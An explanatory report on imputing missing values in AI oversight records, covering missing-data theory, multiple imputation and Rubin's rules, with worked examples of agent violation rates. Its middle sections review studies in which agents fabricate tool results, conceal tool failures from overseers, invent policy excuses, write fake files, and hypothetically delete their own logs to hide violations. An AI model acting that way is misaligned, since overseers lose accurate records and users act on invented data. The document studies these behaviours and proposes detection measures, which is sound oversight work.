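# Using Model-Imputed Values as Evidence in AI Oversight and Evaluation

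## Gaps in oversight records and how they come to be filled

Imputation replaces a missing measurement with a constructed value. Survey agencies have done this for decades. When someone skips a question in the Current Population Survey, the US Census Bureau fills in an answer from a person of similar age, race and sex, as the economist Charles Manski (2022) explains in *Inference with Imputed Data*. People who oversee AI systems now have similar gaps in their records. Transcripts go missing, tests are not run, or tools return nothing usable, and an AI model often supplies the missing value. The value's worth as evidence depends largely on why the gap exists.

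### The records and what they decide

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with software around it, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "log" for any record that such a system generates in use, including timestamps and error codes. The transcript is the main readable part of the log, consisting of the task instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known solutions that developers and evaluators use to score models. A model judge is an AI model that assigns grades or labels, such as "this session broke a rule", in place of a human.

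Developers, outside evaluators and the companies that deploy agents all act on these records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, despite known limits in what the benchmarks measure. Logs matter more after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls for monitoring to establish whether a system still works as expected in real use and to catch drift and side effects that no one foresaw in testing.

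Sometimes the decision is urgent. When an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project, AISI terminated all the evaluation runs within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, to find out whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. If a fifth of the transcripts had been missing, staff could not have answered that question for those runs.

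A score is a poor substitute for a lost transcript. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a pass rate alone would have made those refusals look like a lack of skill.

### Four kinds of gap

The most common gap is probably the missing human label. Many of AISI's transcripts were as long as a novel, so it is impractical for people to mark thousands of them "violation" or "no violation". Instead, a model judge reads them all, people read a few, and the judge's verdicts fill in for the missing human ones. These verdicts can be wrong, and Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript and sometimes favour the output of models similar to themselves. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan,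 2026), a review for economists, therefore bases the credibility of machine-made labels on a validation sample, a subset (ideally drawn at random) for which someone also made the trusted measurement.

Unmeasured benchmark scores are a different kind of gap. Running every model on every benchmark is expensive, so a table of scores by model and benchmark has empty cells. Statistical methods can predict a missing score from the model's scores on other benchmarks and other models' scores on the same benchmark.

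Log entries can also be missing because nobody kept them. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the metrics, logs and traces of agent systems are often unreliable or incomplete. Some of these gaps are by design. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that developers on Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, can see logs only in a rolling window, with no searchable history. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring.

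Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, add that even a surviving log often leaves out retries, fallbacks and approvals. They imagine an agent that queries customer records and tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the content, gets a human's approval and sends it. If the log holds only the query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or bypassed it. For rules such as "this tool requires prior approval", Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts, which are "comply", "violate" and undecidable from the record. An analyst who still wants an answer has to reconstruct the missing step from whatever evidence survives, or estimate it.

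The last kind arises when a tool fails and the agent guesses. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, describe a hypothetical banking tool that returns garbled characters and an agent that reports a precise balance anyway. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging the problem. Unlike using a model judge, predicting a score or reconstructing a log, this happens without anyone choosing it, and the invented balance can then appear in the transcript as if the agent had looked it up.

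The four also differ in whether anyone can still make the missing measurement. A person can read the transcript later, and an evaluator can run the benchmark later. Log entries that the server has deleted may be impossible to recover. A second call to the banking tool returns the current balance, which may differ from the balance when the agent answered.

A summary of a transcript that still exists is not imputation. The summary may be wrong or omit an important line, but a reader who doubts it can check the transcript. If someone deletes the transcript and keeps the summary, anything an analyst then infers about steps the summary does not mention is a filled value, even if it seems close to the source.

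### What the terms mean

An invented example illustrates the vocabulary. A company runs an agent for 10,000 sessions, and a separate counter records each session's start time and length. Transcripts survive for 8,000 sessions and are lost for the other 2,000. Reviewers, whose verdicts are assumed to be correct, find a rule violation in 80 of the surviving transcripts, or 1.0%. Company policy is to withdraw the agent if more than 2% of all sessions contain a violation.

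The 8,000 verdicts are observed values because the people meant to record them did so. Observed values can still be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite observed scores from one set of agent tasks in which a scoring bug understated a Claude model's performance by 16%. An imputed, or filled, value is one that a model or rule supplies where no measurement exists.

For each session $i$, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 if it did not. The missingness indicator $R_i$ is 1 if someone observed $Y_i$ and 0 if it is missing. This notation comes from *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data* in Stef van Buuren's online textbook on missing data. We want to estimate $Q$, the share of violations among all 10,000 sessions, including the lost ones. The share among the surviving 8,000 is only an estimate of $Q$. The textbook's section *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works* explains that a quantity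 like $Q$ describes the whole population, so we could calculate it exactly only from the full data.

The notation assumes two things that do not always hold for oversight records. The first is that $R$ is known. In Van Buuren's counterexample, a questionnaire has a list of diseases to tick, and an empty box may mean "I don't have this" or "I skipped the question". Nobody can tell which from the data. Nian and colleagues encounter the same ambiguity in agent logs, where a missing approval step may never have happened or may have happened without being recorded. In the session example, the counter resolves the ambiguity because it shows 2,000 more sessions than there are transcripts. Without the counter, the company would see only 8,000 sessions and would not know that any were missing.

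Imputation also assumes that each missing value exists. A patient who has died has no quality-of-life score for a statistician to fill in. Similarly, a session that crashed before the agent received its task has no verdict to recover, and it belongs in a separate category.

### Why the gap is there

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that produced the gaps. Statisticians now use three classes of missing data that grew out of his answer. Here, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ denotes everything the records contain, including session lengths, and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ denotes the lost values.

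Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of a gap is unrelated to any data, seen or unseen:

$$\Pr(R=0 \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = \Pr(R=0)$$

The textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the everyday example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A similar case in oversight is a disk failure that destroys 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts, when chance alone determined which transcripts were stored on that disk. The remaining 8,000 are then as good as a random sample, so 1.0% is a fair estimate for all 10,000.

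Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of a gap depends only on data that someone did observe:

$$\Pr(R=0 \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = \Pr(R=0 \mid Y_{\text{obs}})$$

The name "missing at random" misleads most people at first, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose the logging software tends to cut off long sessions, which makes their transcripts unusable. The usable transcripts cover 2,000 long sessions with 50 violations (2.5%) and 6,000 short ones with 30 (0.5%), for an overall rate of 1.0%. The counter shows that 1,800 long sessions and 200 short ones were lost. If, among sessions of the same length, loss is unrelated to violations, the lost sessions should contain about 45 + 1 = 46 violations. That makes 126 violations in 10,000 sessions, or 1.26%. The company can correct the raw rate only because the counter recorded session length. Statisticians call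 gaps of this kind "ignorable", but the analyst still has to include length in the calculation.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap depends on the lost value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. The formula does not simplify in this case. For example, an agent that deletes files it should leave alone might also delete its own log directory, so that violating sessions vanish more often than clean ones. If two thirds of all violating sessions disappeared this way, there were originally 240 rather than the 80 that remain, and the true rate is 2.4%, above the company's limit. The 8,000 surviving transcripts would look the same as they do after a disk failure.

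No test on the records alone can tell MAR from MNAR, because the test would need the missing values. The textbook recommends checking against outside validation data. Whether a gap is MAR or MNAR also depends on what else the company recorded. If the counter had not stored session length, the truncation of long sessions would be an MNAR problem, because long sessions break rules more often and nothing in the records would account for that.

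The use of these terms has shifted over time. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's original paper does not mention MCAR and instead uses the term "observed at random". They also find that Rubin's MAR concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. An auditor who reads "we assume MAR" in a technical appendix may have to ask which version the analyst meant.

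### Filling 2,000 sessions with "no violation"

Dubois and colleagues say an analyst can exclude affected logs, impute the missing values, or proceed with incomplete data, depending on the goals of the analysis. In their worked example, they filter out empty and incomplete runs, leaving 1,247 transcripts. This is reasonable for their purpose of checking whether an evaluation worked as intended. It is riskier when estimating a violation rate, because a run may be incomplete due to something the agent did. In the session example, exclusion gives a rate of 1.0%, which is a fair estimate after a random disk failure but too low in the other two cases.

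Now suppose the company wants a complete table and fills in each lost session with its most likely value. About 99 of every 100 surviving sessions are clean, so a model that predicts each lost session separately, with no other information, would fill in "no violation" all 2,000 times. The table then shows 80 violations in 10,000 sessions, or 0.8%.

Manski's algebra makes the source of the error plain. A mean computed from a filled table is a weighted average of the observed part and the filled part:

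$$0.8 \times 1.0\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 0.8\%$$

As the data grows, such an estimate converges to the true value only if the filled-in values have the same average as the true values of the missing cases. Here, that would require all 2,000 lost sessions to be clean. Nobody at the company believes this or decided to assume it. The assumption came from the rule for filling in values, which looks sensible for each session on its own.

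The rule would even pass an accuracy check. If 1.0% of the lost sessions contained violations, the same rate as in the others, "no violation" would be correct for 1,980 of the 2,000, or 99%, but the estimate for the whole population would be a fifth too low. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) warn in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* that testing survey imputations for accuracy alone favours values that are too uniform and that understate the uncertainty. Random draws would do better here. If each lost session had a 1% chance of being filled with "violation", about 20 would be, and the estimated rate would return to roughly 1.0%. Rubin later devised rules for combining several such rounds of draws so that the stated uncertainty includes their spread.

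In the completed table, 80 of the 10,000 rows hold a 1 and 9,920 hold a 0, and the 2,000 imputed zeros look the same as the 7,920 that reviewers recorded. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives about 0.63% to 0.97% for this table and about 0.78% to 1.22% for the 8,000 real verdicts alone. Losing a fifth of the transcripts therefore appears to have made the estimate more precise, but if the true rate is 1.0%, the narrower interval does not contain it.

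In the disk-failure case, the company still makes the right decision, because 0.8% and 1.0% are both well under the 2% limit. In the deleted-directories case, the table also shows 0.8%, but the company keeps an agent that its own policy would withdraw. Manski quotes the Census Bureau's admission, in a document on a housing survey, that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values", and treats such frankness as an exception. The company's table carries no such warning. One extra column holding $R$ would mark the 2,000 imputed zeros, and a reader could then at least work out worst-case bounds, which are the rates if none or all of the lost sessions broke a rule.

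## When AI agents fill gaps without saying so

The indicator $R$ helps only if someone sets it correctly. A company that fills 2,000 lost sessions with "no violation" knows which rows it filled and can mark them. But when an agent invents a bank balance without flagging it, whoever builds a table from the transcript enters $R=1$ for a value that nobody observed. Statistical corrections for missing data then can't help, because the table records the invented value as observed.

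### How a failed call turns into an ordinary reading

In the banking example from Sethi and colleagues, the agent's call is correct, but the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". A log that keeps the status but drops the value shows a successful call just before the agent's invented balance.

A failure is signalled when the reply indicates it, for example with a timeout message. In an unsignalled failure, the reply has a success status but its content is empty, redacted, garbled or otherwise unusable.

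Real tools fail in this way too. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that connects agents to scientific databases. It confirmed 91 unsignalled failures in 15 tools, including 52 that arose in the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 in the wrapper code that passes replies to the agent. In a typical case, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". The audit tested only suspected failures, so the count is not a failure rate, but it suggests that many such failures start before the data reaches the agent.

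An invented value can also end up in records outside the transcript. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test run in which an agent wrote that it could see a reservation page, although it had taken no snapshot of one. The agent then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. Someone who opened the calendar later would have no reason to doubt the events.

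### How often agents do it

Sethi and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,024 items to measure what a model does after a tool fails. The items cover 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, flights and medical results, and eight types of failure. Each query asks for an exact value that the model can get only from the tool. The model has to call the tool, but every call, including retries, returns the same unusable payload, so the only correct response is to say that retrieval failed.

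A model judge reads the payload, the response and the tool's description, then assigns one of four labels. An honest report withholds the value and gives the failed retrieval as the reason. An unfaithful refusal withholds it for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. A hedged response gives a value with a warning. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, which includes repeating "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance. The dishonest rate is the share of responses labeled as fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

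The main results use the 688 items where the requested value falls within the tool's declared purpose. They exclude the other 336 because a model that declines on the grounds that the tool does not offer the value may be telling the truth. With a prompt instructing the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. Only one of 5,111 responses across the experiments was hedged, so an auditor cannot rely on the wording to reveal a doubtful value.

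The type of failure made an enormous difference. Each row below covers 86 items:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
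| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The 45.3% probably overstates the danger to a reader of the record, because the fabrication label covers both invented balances and responses that repeat the redaction mark as the answer. The figure may include some of the latter, which most people would notice. An invented balance is much harder to spot.

These rates apply only after a tool has failed, and they average 18.8% over the six unsignalled types. In the session example, suppose that each of the 8,000 surviving sessions contains one lookup and that 2% of lookups fail without a signal. About 30 of the resulting 160 failures would end in an invented value or a false excuse. Those 30 may barely change an average over all 8,000 sessions, but they all occur in sessions where a tool failed, which are the sessions someone investigating tool faults would need.

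The dishonest rate also depended on the prompt. It was 10.17% when the prompt did not mention tool output and 24.67% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a software framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited included instructions to the model on what to do when a tool fails.

### Declaring the retrieval status

Sethi and colleagues propose requiring the model to write one line before answering, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. With two other instructions, which told the model to verify the payload but gave it no FAILED option, the rate was 4.51% and 6.54%. They conclude that the models lacked a permitted alternative to answering.

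That explanation is plausible, but part of the gain may come from the instruction's list of most of the benchmark's unusable payloads, including nulls, redactions and unreadable text. The instruction also worked less well with CrewAI's prompt on systems held back for testing, where the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Every payload in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would score perfectly. A company would therefore need to test the instruction on working tools before relying on it.

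The main results are also limited because they come from a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family. One person checked the judge on a sample of 30 items. Three further models showed the same pattern in a smaller set of conditions, but the rates may not carry over to other developers' models. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on everyday tasks. Google and Qwen models often filled in missing information without stating the assumption, while most GPT and Claude models stated theirs.

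Newer models may also invent results less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts that required a tool the model did not have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the data look complete

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether models notice wrong values that are harder to spot than garbled ones. Six models worked through multi-step tasks in which some tool calls returned values that had been changed but kept their format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. A judge recorded whether the models treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had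 worked, so 58.8% overstates how often they detected wrong values.

Kraishan also told two Claude models to check each result after every call, but this did not improve detection of the wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A declared retrieval status would probably not help much here either, because the model has to detect a fault before it can declare it. In these trials, the agent passes on a wrong value it observed rather than filling a gap, and the payload in the log would support its answer.

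Partial data fall in between. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested four agents in 2,100 runs with planted faults. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. One agent that had received half the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. Its total was about a third too low because it counted every missing row as zero, which is arithmetically the same mistake as filling lost sessions with "no violation".

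In 91% of runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call no more than once. Another experiment in the same study varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but fabrication on partial data went from 38% to 40%.

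It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. Fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points when the same agents had to act without writing out their reasoning first. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Switching to a reasoning model is therefore not a safe substitute for checking the payload.

### Empty results and empty files

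Empty replies are hard to judge because they can be correct. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models replies that had a success status but were empty, null, malformed or nearly empty. In 56.6% of 396 valid responses, the model presented the gap as a real finding, for instance that no profile data existed for a user. This is higher than the 8.1% for empty results in the table above, probably partly because the definitions differ. If a database returns an empty list with a success status, "no records found" is often a reasonable report.

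The grading rules in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) count a search tool that returns "no results" as working. But a failed search could return the same reply, just as an empty box on a disease questionnaire could mean "none" or "not answered". Only the tool's designer can resolve this ambiguity, by giving the two cases different replies.

Singh also found that when the prompt asked the model to prioritise privacy and data security, invented policy excuses rose from 1 in 396 responses to 15 in 380. Such excuses are still rare, but an operator who reads one will think that a safeguard worked when in fact a tool broke.

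*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that they could not honestly complete. One task supplied a sensor file with a nine-column header and no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the file and issued a maintenance schedule for them. An engineer who saw only the schedule might well have acted on it.

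Yang and colleagues write that every model generated synthetic data in all three missing-data tasks, but in their repeat runs this happened in 36 of 63 (57%), and in 13 of the 63 the model did not disclose it. The prompt in these runs forbade the model to stop or report failure. Without that instruction, undisclosed fabrication fell to 2 of 63, but the number of runs with synthetic data hardly changed, at 35, so the prompt mostly affected whether the model disclosed the fabrication. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only three tasks and agreement between the human graders was not measured, but a drop from 13 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

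### How the obstacle changes behaviour

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, compared several obstacles using 200 tasks and 11 models. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. When the file opened but lacked the needed information, the figure was 76.4%. When the requested file was unreadable but a readable file with a similar name was next to it, agents used the other file without saying so 53.6% of the time.

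The remaining tasks asked the agent to download a document. When there was no download tool, agents kept quiet about the failure in 72% of cases and wrote a fake copy of the file in 22%. When the document itself did not exist, they kept quiet in 61% of cases and faked the file in 45%. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. GPT-5 concealed the missing download tool in 72.5% of cases but never concealed that the document did not exist.

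Agents hid many of the file-reading failures even though the broken tools returned error messages, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash hid no timeouts or server errors. One reason is that many of the tasks required a specific answer format, such as one option from a list, which left no room to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2.

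Task length probably matters too. In the account-balance benchmark, the model answers directly after the failed lookup, whereas in a longer task the agent writes its final report several steps after the error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also used multi-step tasks, in which agents fabricated in 13% to 15% of runs even after being explicitly refused access. Some of those may be ordinary mistakes, since the grading counted any wrong answer stated as fact as a fabrication. Still, the final answer may not mention an error that appears in the log.

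### Deception or a badly specified task

Guo and colleagues call an agent deceptive when its final report implies more success than its actions support, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compares the report with the actions, but describes the behaviour as a mismatch and avoids the word "deceptive". It counts an agent that uses another source and discloses it as faithful. This seems the better definition for someone who has to use the record, because a disclosed substitute is a filled value that has been labelled.

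Much of the evidence suggests that the task was badly specified. A prompt that demands an answer and never mentions failure gives the model little reason to report failure, and a single added instruction removed most of the dishonesty in the account-balance benchmark. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an agent that could not read scanned bills invented the figures and put them in a spreadsheet. The paper suggests that training may also reinforce this behavior if it rewards the existence of an output without checking the steps.

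Unclear instructions do not explain every case, though. In some logs from Guo and colleagues, the agent searches for a drug dose, records that it found none, and then gives a specific dose. Three models still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures when explicitly told not to guess and to report anomalies. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, a Qwen model without an API key wrote a fake reply from the service, including a message ID and usage statistics. A model that has seen many such replies might produce the ID only because the format includes one, even though the result looks like forged evidence.

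None of these experiments establishes what the models intended, and the right remedy depends on it. If the task design is at fault, developers can make failure an acceptable outcome, loosen answer formats and largely trust the status the agent reports. If the agent is hiding failures, it can write a false "OK" as easily as a false balance, so the status has to come from outside the agent. An overseer who cannot tell which is true should plan for the second case, because an external status works in both.

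### Telling a reading from a guess

A correct value does not show whether the agent looked it up. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 50 runs in which an agent extracted values from technical datasheets without the tools it needed to find or cross-check them. The experimenters then set each value to one that passed the accuracy check, so scoring the values flagged none of the runs. A program that read the record of tool calls flagged all 50. The program checks only whether a call took place, so it would not flag an agent that opened the wrong document.

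Reading the agent's account of its work is not much better. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked model judges to find runs where an agent claimed success but had failed. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service style benchmark (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), partly because confident closing language misled them. Summaries can repeat the error. When Wang and colleagues used a model to label the steps of the agent in the scanned-bills example, the label still described extracting data from receipts.

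A record therefore has to keep the raw tool output beside the value the agent reported, and link that value to the call that supposedly produced it, so that software can compare them. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, and it recomputes totals from the returned rows. These checks, together with a second model that supervised the agent's steps, cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

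They helped much less with partial data, where the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total of 32,000 dollars does follow from the rows the agent received. Catching the error also requires recording how many rows the tool should have returned, just as the company needed a separate session counter to discover that 2,000 transcripts were missing. The software around the tool is the natural place to compare the expected and actual row counts and set the status to "failed" before the agent sees the reply. Sethi and colleagues propose a similar way to turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones, but have not yet tested it.

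## Multiple imputation: how to carry the uncertainty of a filled value

A company that marks its filled values still has to report how uncertain its results are. If 2,000 of 10,000 verdicts are filled in, the violation rate is less certain than it would be if all 10,000 were real. Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, is the standard way to calculate how much less certain it is. The analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, runs the same analysis on every completed table, and counts the variation between the results as part of the uncertainty.

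### What a fill can add

An imputer, whether a person, a statistical program or a language model, builds a filled value from the observed data and assumptions about the missing data. A model judge that has no access to a lost transcript can still return a verdict on it, and the verdict may be right, but it adds no information beyond the data and assumptions the company already had.

Filling in missing values can improve an estimate when the imputer has other data about the missing cases. For example, when the logging software cut off long transcripts, the counter still recorded their session lengths.

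An analyst can benefit from data that only the imputer has. Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, imagine an analyst estimating the average income of Asian Americans from a survey. Both income and the chance of answering depend on whether a person was born in the United States, but the analyst's file does not include birthplace. If the imputer knows birthplace and fills in missing incomes separately for US-born and foreign-born people, the analyst gets a valid average from the completed file.

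Outside knowledge can also help, although it is harder to check. If another company had measured the same agent's violation rate, an imputer could use that figure for the lost sessions, which would help if the agent behaves similarly at both companies. Manski argues that there is rarely good reason to think an imputer's distribution for the missing values is close to the true one. A language model's training data is also outside knowledge, but it is even harder to check because nobody can list the records behind a particular filled value.

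### The procedure and Rubin's rules

Take the disk failure that destroyed 2,000 transcripts by chance, and suppose the company has no auxiliary data. The quantity of interest $Q$ is now the agent's underlying violation rate, meaning the rate over a very long run of similar sessions, so the 10,000 sessions are themselves a sample. Multiple imputation then goes as follows:

1. Fit a model for the missing values to the observed data. Here the model has a single parameter, the probability that a session contains a violation, and the 8,000 verdicts put it at 1.0%.
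2. Draw a value of that parameter from the range that the data leave plausible. One round might use 0.9% and the next 1.1%.
3. Draw each missing verdict using the parameter from step 2. At 0.9%, about 18 of the 2,000 lost sessions get "violation", and at 1.1% about 22 do.
4. Analyse the completed table as if it had no gaps, and keep the estimate $\hat Q_\ell$ and its variance $U_\ell$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $m$ completed tables, then combine the results.

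The combining formulas go by the name of Rubin's rules. The final estimate is the average over the rounds, and its uncertainty has a part from within the rounds and a part from between them:

$$\bar Q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\hat Q_\ell,\qquad \bar U=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}U_\ell,\qquad B=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}(\hat Q_\ell-\bar Q)^2$$

$$T=\bar U+\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

The within-variance $\bar U$ is the uncertainty that would remain if no verdicts were missing, since even 10,000 real verdicts are only a sample. The between-variance $B$ measures how much the estimate varies between rounds of fills. The extra $B/m$ accounts for the small difference between an average over $m$ rounds and the average over infinitely many.

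*Why and when multiple imputation works*, from van Buuren's textbook, derives the sum from a standard identity for variances:

$$V(Q\mid Y_{\text{obs}})=E\big[V(Q\mid Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}})\mid Y_{\text{obs}}\big]+V\big[E(Q\mid Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}})\mid Y_{\text{obs}}\big]$$

If the analyst had the missing verdicts, they could calculate an estimate and its variance in the usual way. Without them, the analyst has to average that variance over all plausible sets of verdicts (the first term) and add the variance of the estimates across those sets (the second term). Each round of fills is one plausible set, so $\bar U$ approximates the first term and $B$ the second. Analysts traditionally used 3, 5 or 10 rounds, but the textbook now suggests more, such as 50.

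The share of the variance due to the gaps is

$$\lambda=\frac{(1+1/m)B}{T}$$

The fraction of missing information, $\gamma$, is nearly the same thing but also allows for the limited number of rounds:

$$\gamma=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+3}\lambda+\frac{2}{\nu+3}$$

Here $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom, which sets how much wider the final interval should be than a normal interval. Many publications confuse $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The confusion does little harm in large samples, but in the textbook's example, a regression of body mass index on age with 10 rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.22 and $\gamma$ is 0.31. Statisticians call a fraction of 0.2 modest, 0.3 moderately large and 0.5 high. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, the model that produced the filled values influences the result more than the analysis does.

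Rubin's original formula for the degrees of freedom was $\nu_{\text{old}}=(m-1)/\lambda^2$, which can produce absurd values in small samples. Suppose a pilot test has 50 graded sessions, 10 of the grades are lost at random, and the analyst uses 50 rounds. The formula gives about 1,190 degrees of freedom from 50 sessions. Barnard and Rubin corrected this in 1999. If the complete data would have $\nu_{\text{com}}$ degrees of freedom, then

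$$\nu_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\nu_{\text{com}}+1}{\nu_{\text{com}}+3}\,\nu_{\text{com}}(1-\lambda),\qquad \nu=\frac{\nu_{\text{old}}\,\nu_{\text{obs}}}{\nu_{\text{old}}+\nu_{\text{obs}}}$$

With $\nu_{\text{com}}=49$, the pilot test gets about 36. For 10,000 sessions the correction makes no practical difference.

### The calculation for 2,000 lost sessions

With a violation rate of 1.0%, the variance for a complete table of 10,000 sessions is

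$$\bar U=\frac{0.01\times0.99}{10{,}000}=9.9\times10^{-7}$$

Only the filled fifth of the table changes between rounds, and it does so for two reasons. The rate drawn in step 2 has a variance of $0.0099/8{,}000=1.2375\times10^{-6}$, because it comes from 8,000 verdicts. The draws in step 3 add $0.0099/2{,}000=4.95\times10^{-6}$. The fills have a weight of 0.2 in the estimate, so with many rounds

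$$B=0.2^2\times(1.2375+4.95)\times10^{-6}=2.475\times10^{-7}$$

$$T=9.9\times10^{-7}+2.475\times10^{-7}=1.2375\times10^{-6}$$

This is exactly $0.0099/8{,}000$, the variance from the 8,000 observed verdicts alone. The estimate of 1.0% and the 95% interval of 0.78% to 1.22% are the same as without imputation. The fraction of missing information is $0.2475/1.2375=0.2$, the same as the share of sessions lost. This is as it should be, because the fills were based only on the 8,000 verdicts.

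Less careful methods give narrower intervals. In the table below, the last column shows how often the interval would contain the true rate if the whole exercise were repeated many times, using the normal approximation:

| Treatment of the 2,000 lost sessions | Stated variance (× 10⁻⁷) | Typical 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 0.01 for each one and count it as observed | 7.92 | 0.83% to 1.17% | 88% |
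| Fill once at random and count the fills as observed | 9.90 | 0.80% to 1.20% | 90% |
| Fill many times, always at a rate of exactly 1.0% | 11.88 | 0.79% to 1.21% | 94.5% |
| Fill many times, with a new draw of the rate each time | 12.375 | 0.78% to 1.22% | 95% |
| Leave them out | 12.375 | 0.78% to 1.22% | 95% |

Treating the filled values as observed, as in the first two rows, understates the variance by about a third, even though the estimate is right on average. In the second row, the true variance is about 14.4 × 10⁻⁷ because a single random fill adds its own noise. The intervals look similar because only a fifth of the data is missing, and the differences grow quickly as the missing share increases.

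Auxiliary data that helps predict the lost verdicts can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the company still has its permission system's alerts for all 10,000 sessions. Among the surviving sessions, 100 had an alert, and reviewers found a violation in 72 of those. They found the other 8 violations among the 7,900 sessions without an alert. Of the lost sessions, 25 had an alert. If the company fills in the lost verdicts separately for sessions with and without alerts, the estimate stays at 1.0%, but $B$ falls to about $0.9\times10^{-7}$ and the fraction of missing information falls to 0.08. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 9,200 real verdicts.

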